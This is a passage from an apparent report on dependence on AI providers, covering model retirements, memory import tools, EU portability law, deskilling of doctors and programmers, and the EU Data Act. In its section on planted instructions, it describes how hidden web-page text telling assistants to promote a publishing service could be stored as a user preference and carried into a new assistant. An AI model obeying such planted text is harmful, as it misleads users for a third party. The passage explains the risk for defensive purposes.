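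Google publishes shutdown dates for individual models. On 1 January 2027, it will also double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it is keeping (Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026)). Such an increase is unusual for a closed model, but it hurts a customer that spends little on tokens less than a withdrawal would. If the law firm from the earlier example paid $5,000 a year for such a model, it would rather pay $10,000 than rebuild its assistant.

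A retirement can briefly improve a customer's bargaining position. Suppose $70,000 of the firm's $120,000 switching cost is for new prompts, tests and fine-tuning, which it would need for any new model, including one from its current provider. Once the provider retires the old model, the firm must spend that $70,000 whether it stays or leaves. Leaving then costs only $50,000 more than staying, so the most the provider can add to its yearly price over three years falls from $40,000 to about $17,000.

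The firm gets this advantage only if it has time to test a rival. If it gets 60 days' notice and a security review takes three months, it will probably accept the replacement its provider recommends. OpenAI makes accepting the replacement easier by offering a tool that adapts a customer's code to the new model.

Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. OpenAI shuts them down together with the model they are based on, and it is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Digital Matters reports that existing customers can start new fine-tuning jobs only before 15 December 2026, three weeks earlier than OpenAI first announced. A firm that fine-tuned GPT-4o keeps its training examples but may have to take them to another company. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, which costs less per token. However, Luna reasons before answering by default, which can slow it down, raise the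 total bill and break older software.

### What a provider could do instead

Longer notice mainly helps people who can rebuild what they had. Six months' notice would let the novelist finish a book with GPT-4o while learning GPT-5, but it would only postpone the loss for someone attached to Rui.

Continued paid access would help both. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* said the company was not committing to do the same for other models. OpenAI tells developers they may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which is more realistic for a large company than for a novelist.

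De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the option to return to an old version reduces distress. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update, and some read that their companion had turned cold. In that group, mourning scores were 51 among users who could not go back to the old version and 39 among those who could. Users who had the option but whose companion had not changed scored 16, so being able to go back removed only part of the distress.

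The usual objection to keeping old models available is cost. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with their number. A reader's comment on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* questioned this by pointing to the roughly one hundred models in OpenAI's API. The objection is weaker for GPT-4o because OpenAI kept running versions of it for developers for another eleven months. Still, ChatGPT users who stayed on GPT-4o would have used computing capacity, and OpenAI would have had to keep the old model working with new features.

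Users could pay that cost themselves, but only while there are enough of them. If keeping a model in ChatGPT costs $6 million a year, 50,000 users could cover it by each paying an extra $10 a month. With 5,000 users, each would have to pay an extra $100 a month.

Publishing GPT-4o's weights, its trained parameters, would protect users best because nobody could then withdraw the model. Most people would still need a hosting service to run it. Publication would also give competitors a product that was very expensive to develop, and OpenAI could never recall the model if it turned out to be harmful.

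In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*), but it did not promise continued access. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, research on past models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again, and storing the weights keeps that possible at little expense, but it has set no date, so users cannot plan around a model's return.

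### Safety and unhealthy attachment

Safety was probably not OpenAI's main reason for retiring GPT-4o. The January 2026 notice did not give it as a reason, and business customers and developers kept access, although OpenAI may have thought the risk was lower in business use. OpenAI did have reasons to worry about the model's safety. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and it later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. By late September ChatGPT was switching some sensitive conversations to other models, whichever model the user had chosen.

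Some researchers see the attachment itself as the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement. It also suggests reading the protest as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But the novelist's case shows that a user can have good reason to object even when the new model is more capable. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues more persuasively that regulators have only a limited time to control how such models behave before attachment spreads.

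That is a reason to prevent new attachments, but it doesn't justify cutting off existing users at two weeks' notice. Replika let only people who already had a companion return to the old version, which suggests a compromise. OpenAI could likewise have closed GPT-4o to new users, and set an end date many months ahead. Neither the Replika research nor the GPT-4o studies compared people who kept a model with similar people who lost it, so we don't know whether existing users would have become more attached in the meantime.

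## Moving chat histories and memories between assistants

Someone who leaves ChatGPT can take much of the information the service has stored about them, but not the model's manner. In March 2026, Anthropic and Google each released a tool for importing such information from a rival. Both tools require users to transfer the information themselves.

### What an assistant accumulates

After a year of work on a book, the novelist from the GPT-4o example has a ChatGPT account that holds four kinds of information. The conversation logs contain every draft and reply. Saved facts are things the novelist asked ChatGPT to remember, such as the narrator's age. Inferences are conclusions the software has drawn from many chats, for example that the novelist works better when criticism comes after praise. Links connect the account to other services, for example by giving ChatGPT permission to read the novelist's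 Gmail.

Inferences are becoming a larger part of what assistants store about users. ChatGPT's older memory was a list of separate items. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that combines what it has stored and updates it over time, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*. Users can read a summary of this memory, but it leaves some things out, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

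The table shows what users can move, according to the companies' help pages.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Out: download. In: recent sessions from three rival agents | Out: download. In: no documented tool for rivals' chats | Out: download. In: ZIP file of up to 5 GB |
| Saved facts | Out: copy by hand. In: no documented tool for ordinary chats | Out: copy by hand. In: paste | Out: ask for a list. In: paste |
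| Inferences | Out: whatever ChatGPT writes when asked. In: as for saved facts | Out: copy by hand. In: paste | Out: whatever Gemini writes when asked. In: paste |
| Links to other services | Reconnect, though some agent settings move | Reconnect | Reconnect |

Links to other services are the least portable because a file containing the novelist's Gmail sign-in would let anyone who obtained it read the novelist's mail. Anthropic's desktop app does not copy sign-ins even when it copies a user's work from one configuration to another. Reconnecting a service usually takes minutes.

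An import tool doesn't remove the advantage Google has from already holding a user's Gmail, Photos and Search history. Gemini draws on all three with the user's permission, while a rival needs a connection to each of them.

### A pasted summary or a whole archive

Anthropic's tool "is a prompt", as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on 1 March. The user copies Anthropic's prompt into the old assistant to request every stored memory and anything else it learned from past chats, in the user's own words where possible, and to have it confirm whether the list is complete. The user then pastes the answer into Claude, which picks out the key information and stores it as separate entries.

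A user can move memories by asking the old assistant to list what it remembers about them and giving that list to the new one. This works without the old provider's cooperation. OpenAI could train ChatGPT to refuse such a request, but ChatGPT would then be worse at answering ordinary questions about what it remembers.

Google released its version on 26 March. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, presented it as a way to try Gemini without "starting over from scratch". Users can paste a summary, as with Claude, or download their full history from the old service and upload the ZIP file to Gemini. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains where to find the download button in ChatGPT and Claude, and says the process can take up to a day. Users can then search and continue their old conversations in Gemini. The tool works only for adults with personal accounts.

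A summary would probably give the new assistant the narrator's age and the kind of criticism the novelist likes, but only the archive would include the discarded version of chapter 12 and the discussion of why it failed.

When a summary carries a user's information to a new assistant, the old assistant may not have written down everything it uses, and the new one may not keep everything it receives. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the import experimental and says that Claude focuses on work and may not retain personal details. If the old assistant writes down 70% of what matters and the new one keeps 70% of that, 49% survives.

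Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published figures on how much survives a transfer or how many people have switched with the tools. A researcher could measure survival fairly easily by giving one assistant a hundred facts and preferences over several weeks, moving them, and checking which ones affect the new assistant's answers. Counting switchers would require the companies' records. Google promoted its tool again in *ICYMI* (2026), a post of 19 November, so it evidently still thinks the tool can win users, but the post is little evidence of how many it has won.

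Stored information may be most of the switching cost for chatbot users. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* says there isn't much of a learning curve and that the main challenge is moving the saved context. If starting again would take $60 worth of the novelist's time, ChatGPT could be worth up to $5 a month less to the novelist than a rival over the next year and still keep their business. An import that halved the switching cost would reduce that margin to $2.50 a month.

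An import also makes it easier to use two assistants, because the memory can be kept in both. Number portability lowered phone prices, but each customer still had to choose one carrier for the number. The novelist can try Claude for a month while keeping the old account. The main drawback is that the two memories will gradually diverge.

### Who gains from easy switching

A challenger has more to gain from an import tool than the leader does because the leader has more users to lose. Suppose the leader has 80 million users, the challenger has 20 million, and an import tool leads 5% of a rival's users to switch. The challenger's tool would bring in 4 million people, and the leader's would bring in 1 million.

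Easy export has the opposite effect. If better downloads raised the share of users who leave from 5% to 7%, the leader would lose another 1.6 million users and the challenger another 400,000. The leader would therefore reject a deal with the challenger to make moving easier in both directions, since it would lose 5.6 million users and gain 1.4 million.

Easy export has some benefit for the leading provider, because new users may be more willing to commit to a service they know they can leave. But this benefit shrinks as fewer people remain who have never used an assistant.

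OpenAI's conduct since March fits this pattern. ChatGPT was first, and Android Authority argues that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their memories and history. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page on memory explained how to review, correct and delete memories but described no tool for importing or exporting them.

In coding tools, where Claude Code and Cursor had a strong position, OpenAI acted like a challenger by making it easier to switch. By May it had built an import feature for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* lists what users can bring from another agent, including instructions, settings, reusable skills and the last 30 days of sessions. On 11 August OpenAI announced a broader version in the ChatGPT desktop app, with an option to import later changes automatically. According to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, this version can import work from Claude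 Code, Cursor and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

The difference also has a technical explanation. Coding agents keep much of their setup in files on the user's own computer, where Codex can read them without asking Anthropic or anyone else, while ChatGPT's memory is stored on OpenAI's servers. That explains why imports came sooner for coding agents, but not why OpenAI has no equivalent of Claude's box for pasted text, which would be easy to build.

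### What European law lets people take

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to data portability since 2018. They can obtain the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. The right applies where the company processes the data automatically on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with them.

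The word "provided" matters a great deal for assistants. In 2017 guidance, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted it to include data a company collects by observing someone, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. They excluded what the company infers from that data, such as a health assessment.

On that reading, Article 20 gives the novelist a right to take the prompts and the saved facts, but not ChatGPT's inference about when to offer criticism, even though that inference may be more useful to the next assistant than the narrator's age. The novelist could request a copy of the inference under Article 15, the general right of access, but that article doesn't require a format that another service can import. As providers replace lists of saved facts with continually updated summaries, Article 20 covers less of what makes an assistant feel familiar.

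The exclusion does less harm here than in some other industries. A bank's credit score may depend on data from thousands of other borrowers, so a customer can't reproduce it elsewhere. An assistant's inferences about the novelist come largely from the novelist's own chats, so a rival that receives the full logs can make its own.

That makes Gemini's archive import especially valuable, but in April 2026 Google did not offer either of its import tools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Article 20 requires the old provider to hand over the data but does not require a new provider to accept it. A European could therefore download a year of conversations from ChatGPT and have no tool for importing them into Gemini.

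Article 20 also lets people have their data sent directly from one company to another where this is "technically feasible". The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that Apple, Google and Meta helped to set up, reports that companies have rarely done this. Its paper *A turning point for AI portability* credits the GDPR with making people generally expect to be able to download their data, but describes direct transfer as mostly unfinished and questions whether technical feasibility is still a plausible excuse. Google and Anthropic have shown that importing the data is manageable. For now, though, users have to download and upload it themselves, so people who won't spend an evening doing that get little from the right.

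### A shared format, or a memory the user keeps

The Data Transfer Initiative has published a common format for conversation histories. According to its *AI & Data Portability*, the format covers messages, their context, and metadata such as when each message was written. Without a common format, six assistants would need 30 converters to read each other's files, one for each direction between each pair. With a common format, they would need 12, because each assistant would need one converter to write the format and one to read it.

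Inflection, the maker of the assistant Pi, was the first company to work on the format, in 2024. Data Transfer Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) notes that Inflection was then turning towards business customers. A company losing interest in consumers loses little by helping them leave, so Inflection's support is weak evidence that a market leader would adopt the format.

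Converters also take less work to write than they used to, and Gemini already reads archives from both ChatGPT and Claude. The greater benefit of a standard may be to define what a complete export contains, which is getting harder. When an assistant becomes an agent that works with files and other programs, the information that adapts it to one person may be spread across its memory, its permissions and the user's documents. Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) calls progress so far "inconsistent and very incomplete", though it adds that regulators may find it easier to impose duties when one company supplies both the model and the software around it.

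*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes that users keep their assistants' memories outside any assistant from the start. A "hub" chosen by the user would hold conversations, summaries and records of what the assistant did with other tools. Each assistant would read from the hub and write to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A user who wanted to try Claude would give it access to the hub and would not need to export anything.

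Coding agents suggest that the idea can work, since the instruction files on a programmer's computer already do part of this job. Getting a leading provider to take part is harder. If ChatGPT read from the hub but didn't save its most useful inferences there, the novelist would still lose them by leaving. Moure and colleagues suggest a standard way for applications to share memory through MCP, and penalties if the market doesn't produce independent hubs. One option is to treat forcing customers to use a provider's own memory store as illegal tying, which means making buyers of one product take another. A provider would answer that memory is part of the assistant, as seats are part of a car, and a court might well agree.

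The hub could also become a new source of lock-in, as a router can. The risk is smaller if the user can copy its contents to another hub or keep them on a computer at home.

### Private details and planted instructions

People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and quarrels, and a transfer gives all of this to a second company, whose terms may differ. ChatGPT users with personal accounts can stop OpenAI from training on their chats. But Google says on its help page that it uses chats imported into Gemini to improve its services, including by training models, although users can delete the imported chats.

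The data also concern people who had no say in the move. A sibling's name is one of Google's examples of what Gemini can import, and a long history may include details of that sibling's divorce. Under Article 20, portability must not harm the rights of others, but a provider that receives a ZIP file has no practical way to ask everyone mentioned in it for consent. Anthropic suggests that users edit its request to leave out sensitive information, but they may not remember everything they typed.

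An imported memory can also carry hostile instructions. Suppose the novelist once asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions for assistants to recommend a particular publishing service. If ChatGPT stored this as a preference, the exported summary would list it as the novelist's own, and Claude could not tell where it came from. The novelist could catch it by reading the summary before pasting it. A 5 GB archive is too long to read in full, so the method that preserves more is harder to check.

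The danger is greater for agents because they can act on what they import. OpenAI tells people who move to Codex to review any hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and the permissions that came with imported skills.

These risks are good reasons to show users what they are about to import, to treat imported text as information and never as instructions, and to check who receives a direct transfer. The Data Transfer Initiative runs a registry that vets recipients for security and honest consent procedures. The risks are weaker reasons to keep data with the current provider. The Initiative notes that people already give OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to their local files and passwords because they find the results useful. If the safe routes are poor, some users will give an agent that access instead. A leading provider also has an interest in overstating the risks of leaving,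 so a refusal on security grounds deserves more trust if it comes with a safer alternative.

### Calls to use the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes stricter portability rules than the GDPR, but only on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. A gatekeeper must provide free tools for moving data, including continuous, real-time access for other companies that the user authorises. This duty covers both the data users provide and the data their activity generates. If it applied to ChatGPT, the novelist could let a rival assistant receive each new conversation as it happened. It is debatable whether the duty would also cover ChatGPT's inferences about the novelist.

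When the Commission reviewed the DMA, the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, and others asked it to designate chatbots. But the law applies only to listed types of service, and chatbots are not among them. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues in a white paper that an AI service is therefore covered only if it fits an existing category, such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants.

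Lawmakers wrote the last of these categories, virtual assistants, with Alexa and Siri in mind, though it looks like the most natural fit for ChatGPT. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* explains that a virtual assistant must respond to requests and also either give access to other services or control connected devices. A chatbot that only answered questions would fall outside this definition, but ChatGPT fits it better with each link OpenAI adds to email, files or shops.

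The Commission's review, published on 28 April 2026, made AI and cloud computing a priority for scrutiny under the DMA (MLex's *AI and cloud warrant further DMA scrutiny, EU's review report says* (2026)) but did not designate a chatbot. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that deals with risks to users and the public. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties as risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks, audits, data access and transparency reports. None of these duties gives users a new right to move their memories.

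The decision may still help those who want the DMA to apply. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, far above the 45 million monthly users at which the DMA normally presumes that a service is an important gateway. The Commission has accepted that ChatGPT is a search engine under one law, so it would find it harder to deny that under the other. But a designation on that basis might cover only the search function and leave out the conversations in which the novelist wrote the book.

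## Loss of skill among doctors and programmers who use AI

A novelist who has planned every chapter with ChatGPT for a year may no longer be able to plan one alone. The novelist could switch to Claude, but would find it harder to work without any assistant, which is the only option left if every provider raises its price or lowers its quality at the same time. The evidence that AI weakens skills is stronger for people learning something new than for experts.

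### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the clinics began using AI.

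The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

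Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, a gap that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, so their early results may have been partly luck.

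With the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because they compared it with the unaided work of doctors whose skills it had already weakened. The lower rate could equally be due to a change in the patients.

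If AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably still knew how to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time after decades of practice, and they were still doing almost half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had come to rely on the AI and concentrated less without it.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The trial counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

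| Doctors | Before AI | AI period, switched on | AI period, switched off | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided rate changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result is the closest thing to evidence on how fast skills return, but it is indirect, because a trial that recorded no loss could not measure how long recovery takes. It also doesn't rule out a lasting loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

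Other evidence is mostly reassuring but limited. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

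### Programmers who finish the task but learn less

Programmers who use AI while learning may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

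The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged about 65%. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives 67% in its summary, but the reported gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz fits 65% better.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

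Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
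| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored as well as the group without AI and finished slightly sooner. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. Participants also took the quiz minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence of what they remembered a month later.

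A second experiment used a more capable tool, an agent that edits the user's code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a small web game. Some used the agent, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users did better on the first task but understood their own code much less. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, its users did only slightly better, because they started with more complete code, but they still preferred the agent.

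Beginners using the agent produced code as accurate as that of students who knew more about web programming, but the beginners understood less of it. An employer who looks only at finished work therefore can't tell who could keep working without AI.

Both experiments lasted an hour or two, and researchers know much less about what happens over years of work. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they read less documentation and spent less time stepping through code to find faults, but they reported practically no change in how often they fixed bugs or solved hard problems alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the question remains open because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they have learned.

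### How lost skill raises the price a firm would pay

Suppose ten lawyers at the law firm from the earlier example review contracts. With an assistant, their time costs the firm $640,000 a year and the assistant costs $60,000. Without one, their time for the same work would cost $1 million. The firm would pay up to $360,000 a year for an assistant before it went back to working without one.

Now suppose that each year without practice adds 4% to the time a lawyer would need to do the work unaided. One of the ten original lawyers also leaves each year, and the replacement, who has never worked without AI, would need 50% more time than the original lawyers did at first. After five years, the unaided work would cost $120,000 for each of the five remaining lawyers and $150,000 for each of the five newcomers, or $1.35 million in all. The table shows the effect in thousands of dollars a year. Its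 last column uses the $100,000 limit set by an equally good rival in the earlier example.

| Years of AI use | Lawyers who have worked unaided | Cost of working without AI | Most the firm would pay a sole provider | Most it would pay with an equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,086 | 446 | 100 |
| 3 | 7 | 1,234 | 594 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,350 | 710 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,500 | 860 | 100 |

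The last column stays the same because the rival's assistant can do the work no matter how much the lawyers have forgotten. Loss of skill gives AI providers power as a group, which they could use if they colluded or if a shortage of computing capacity let them all raise prices together. A single provider gains the same power only if it has no close rival, as was nearly true of Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks.

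A weaker rival protects customers less as their skills decline, because they have to do more of the work themselves when they use it. In the earlier example, an open-weight model that needed $25,000 of extra checking limited the provider's price to $75,000. If the lawyers take 35% longer to do that checking, the limit rises to about $84,000.

Lost skill can also make AI less valuable. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were weakest at finding errors, which people need to do when they supervise an AI. If poorer judgement adds $100,000 a year to the cost of checking the assistant's work, the most the firm would pay a sole provider in year five falls from $710,000 to $610,000.

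### When a whole country imports its AI

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one sector adopt the AI and stop employing less skilled workers, who crowd into the rest of the economy and push down wages there. The monopolist charges each firm a fee for access and a further fee for use, and both payments leave the country. Welfare with AI, relative to welfare without it, is

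(*m*₀ / *m*₁)^α × (*F* / (*F* + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (*Y*₁ / *Y*₀).

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the cost of making one unit in the AI-using sector before and after adoption, including the usage fee, and α is that sector's share of consumer spending. *F* is a firm's fixed cost at home, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily consumers switch between firms' products. *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are national income before and after adoption. The middle term accounts for the variety lost when a higher access fee reduces the number of firms.

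Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 3, and AI cuts unit costs by 20%. With no access fee and unchanged income, welfare rises by about 12%. If the access fee is a quarter of *F*, and lower wages and payments abroad reduce income by 10%, welfare is 1.118 × 0.946 × 0.90 = 0.95 times its level without AI, a loss of about 5%. Firms can still find it profitable to adopt AI, because none of them takes account of the effect on wages elsewhere or of the money leaving the country. Capping only one of the two fees may not help, since the monopolist can raise the other.

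In this model, displaced workers limit the price of AI. As their wages fall, a firm can return to human labour more cheaply, so the monopolist has to charge less to keep the firm as a customer. Loss of skill raises this limit because workers take longer to do the same work. If wages fall by 10% but the work takes 35% longer, human labour costs 0.90 × 1.35 = 1.215 times as much as before, and the monopolist can charge more.

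Athey and Scott Morton call the second danger "capability loss". A country that lets an industry close may need years to rebuild its expertise and supply chains, and meanwhile has less leverage over the price of imported AI. They raise this as a question for research but do not model it. The model's bleakest results also depend on there being a single foreign supplier. Competition, including from open models, would lower both fees.

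### When institutions stop needing people

In the law firm's case, people are the customers and AI providers are the suppliers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) deals with relationships in which people are the suppliers. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their votes and spending, because they can strike, refuse orders or withhold cooperation. AI gives employers and governments another source of labour, which improves their outside option.

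Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could permanently remove people's influence without any AI system rebelling. In their account, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Wages then make up less of national income, and governments come to rely on taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens. Redistributing the profits would keep people fed, but they would then depend on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

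Loss of skill can begin before AI can do the job, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A law student who expects AI to review contracts within five years has little reason to learn how, and the firm has little reason to teach it. If the AI arrives late or works badly, the firm has fewer people who can do the work, so it needs the AI even more.

One objection is that voting rights don't depend on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that need other people's labour, and that no society has tested what happens when a state needs almost nobody's. Oil states are a suggestive but limited comparison. Norway has large oil revenues and is a stable democracy, although it was one before it found oil.

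*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while institutions still needed people for important work, those people would keep some leverage. While progress continues, the argument gives a plausible direction of change but doesn't reliably predict when it will happen.

### Didn't people safely give up older skills?

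Most people can't weave cloth and seldom do long division by hand, and they are better off for it because they can spend the time on more useful skills. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the harder thinking to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both.

A rented AI model also leaves its user in a weaker bargaining position than a calculator does, because the model is available only on its provider's terms. A calculator's owner can keep using it whatever its maker decides, and many other companies make them. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware is closer to the calculator's owner, so it can let some skills go with less risk. Ownership doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' concern, however, because owning AI rather than renting it wouldn't make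 a government need its citizens more.

Keeping a skill matters most when people need it to check the AI's work, when few suppliers could replace the current one, or when the work can't wait for someone to relearn it. Doctors who had only stopped concentrating might recover in days or weeks, but a hospital that had gone ten years without training anyone to work unaided would need far longer.

### What it costs to stay in practice

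Regular work without AI can serve as an exit guarantee, because it keeps people able to work unaided and shows what that would cost. If the law firm does a tenth of its contract reviews without AI, it gives up a tenth of the $300,000 that AI saves it each year, or $30,000. If doing these reviews keeps the cost of working without AI at $1.1 million in year five, instead of $1.35 million, the most the firm would pay a sole provider falls from $710,000 to $460,000.

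That $250,000 difference matters only in a year when competition fails and providers can charge the full amount. The practice pays for itself if the firm puts the chance of such a year above 12%. While rivals keep the price below $100,000, the firm would do better to test a second assistant first, which makes switching cheaper.

If a hospital has doctors practise without AI, patients may be harmed. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. At those rates, doing 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would leave adenomas undetected in four more patients. If this practice prevented a six-point fall in detection like the one in Poland, it would offset those four missed cases only if the AI was unavailable for at least about 67 of the other 950 examinations. Doctors could practise on recorded cases without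 putting patients at risk.

The Polish results also give reason to doubt that occasional practice would be enough to preserve doctors' skills. The doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. The fall may have had another cause, in which case doctors may need little extra practice, at least in the first few months.

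Measuring unaided performance costs less than large amounts of extra practice. Zhou's unit at Stanford tracks each doctor's detection rate and inspection time, and helps those with low rates improve. During the unit's three-month trial of an AI system, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the system and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not continue using it. A hospital with such figures knows how much it would lose by refusing a supplier's terms.

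Trainees need more protection than experts because they may have no earlier skill to recover. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials, says the priority for research is how training with AI affects later unaided work. For programmers, one quick precaution is to ask the AI to explain its code. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who did so took about four and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI do everything, and scored far higher.

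Individual firms will probably keep too little capacity to work without AI. Each firm pays the full cost of keeping its own staff in practice, but a provider that charges everyone the same price is restrained only if many customers could leave. Professional bodies could spread the cost more evenly by requiring every new doctor or lawyer to show that they can do the core work without AI. Governments could pay to keep some people in practice in services that can't stop during an outage. These measures would strengthen customers' position against AI providers, but they would do little for the workers Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because an employer that can get the same work more cheaply from AI doesn't need to hire people who can still do it.

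## The EU Data Act: a legal right to switch

Customers can do a lot to limit their own dependence, but they can't make a provider hand over their data or keep a service running while they move. The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, has required cloud providers to do both since 12 September 2025. From 12 January 2027, it also bans them from charging customers to switch. The Act does a lot to help customers move stored data, but much less to address what makes one AI model hard to replace with another.

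### From notice to erasure

Suppose the law firm from the earlier example is in Dublin and rents its contract-review assistant as an online service. On 1 February 2027 it tells the provider that it is moving to a rival. Article 25 sets limits for each step of the switch, and the provider must write these limits into the contract.

| Step | Limit | Date for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two months at most | Ends by 1 April |
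| Transition, with the provider's help | Normally 30 days at most | Ends by 1 May |
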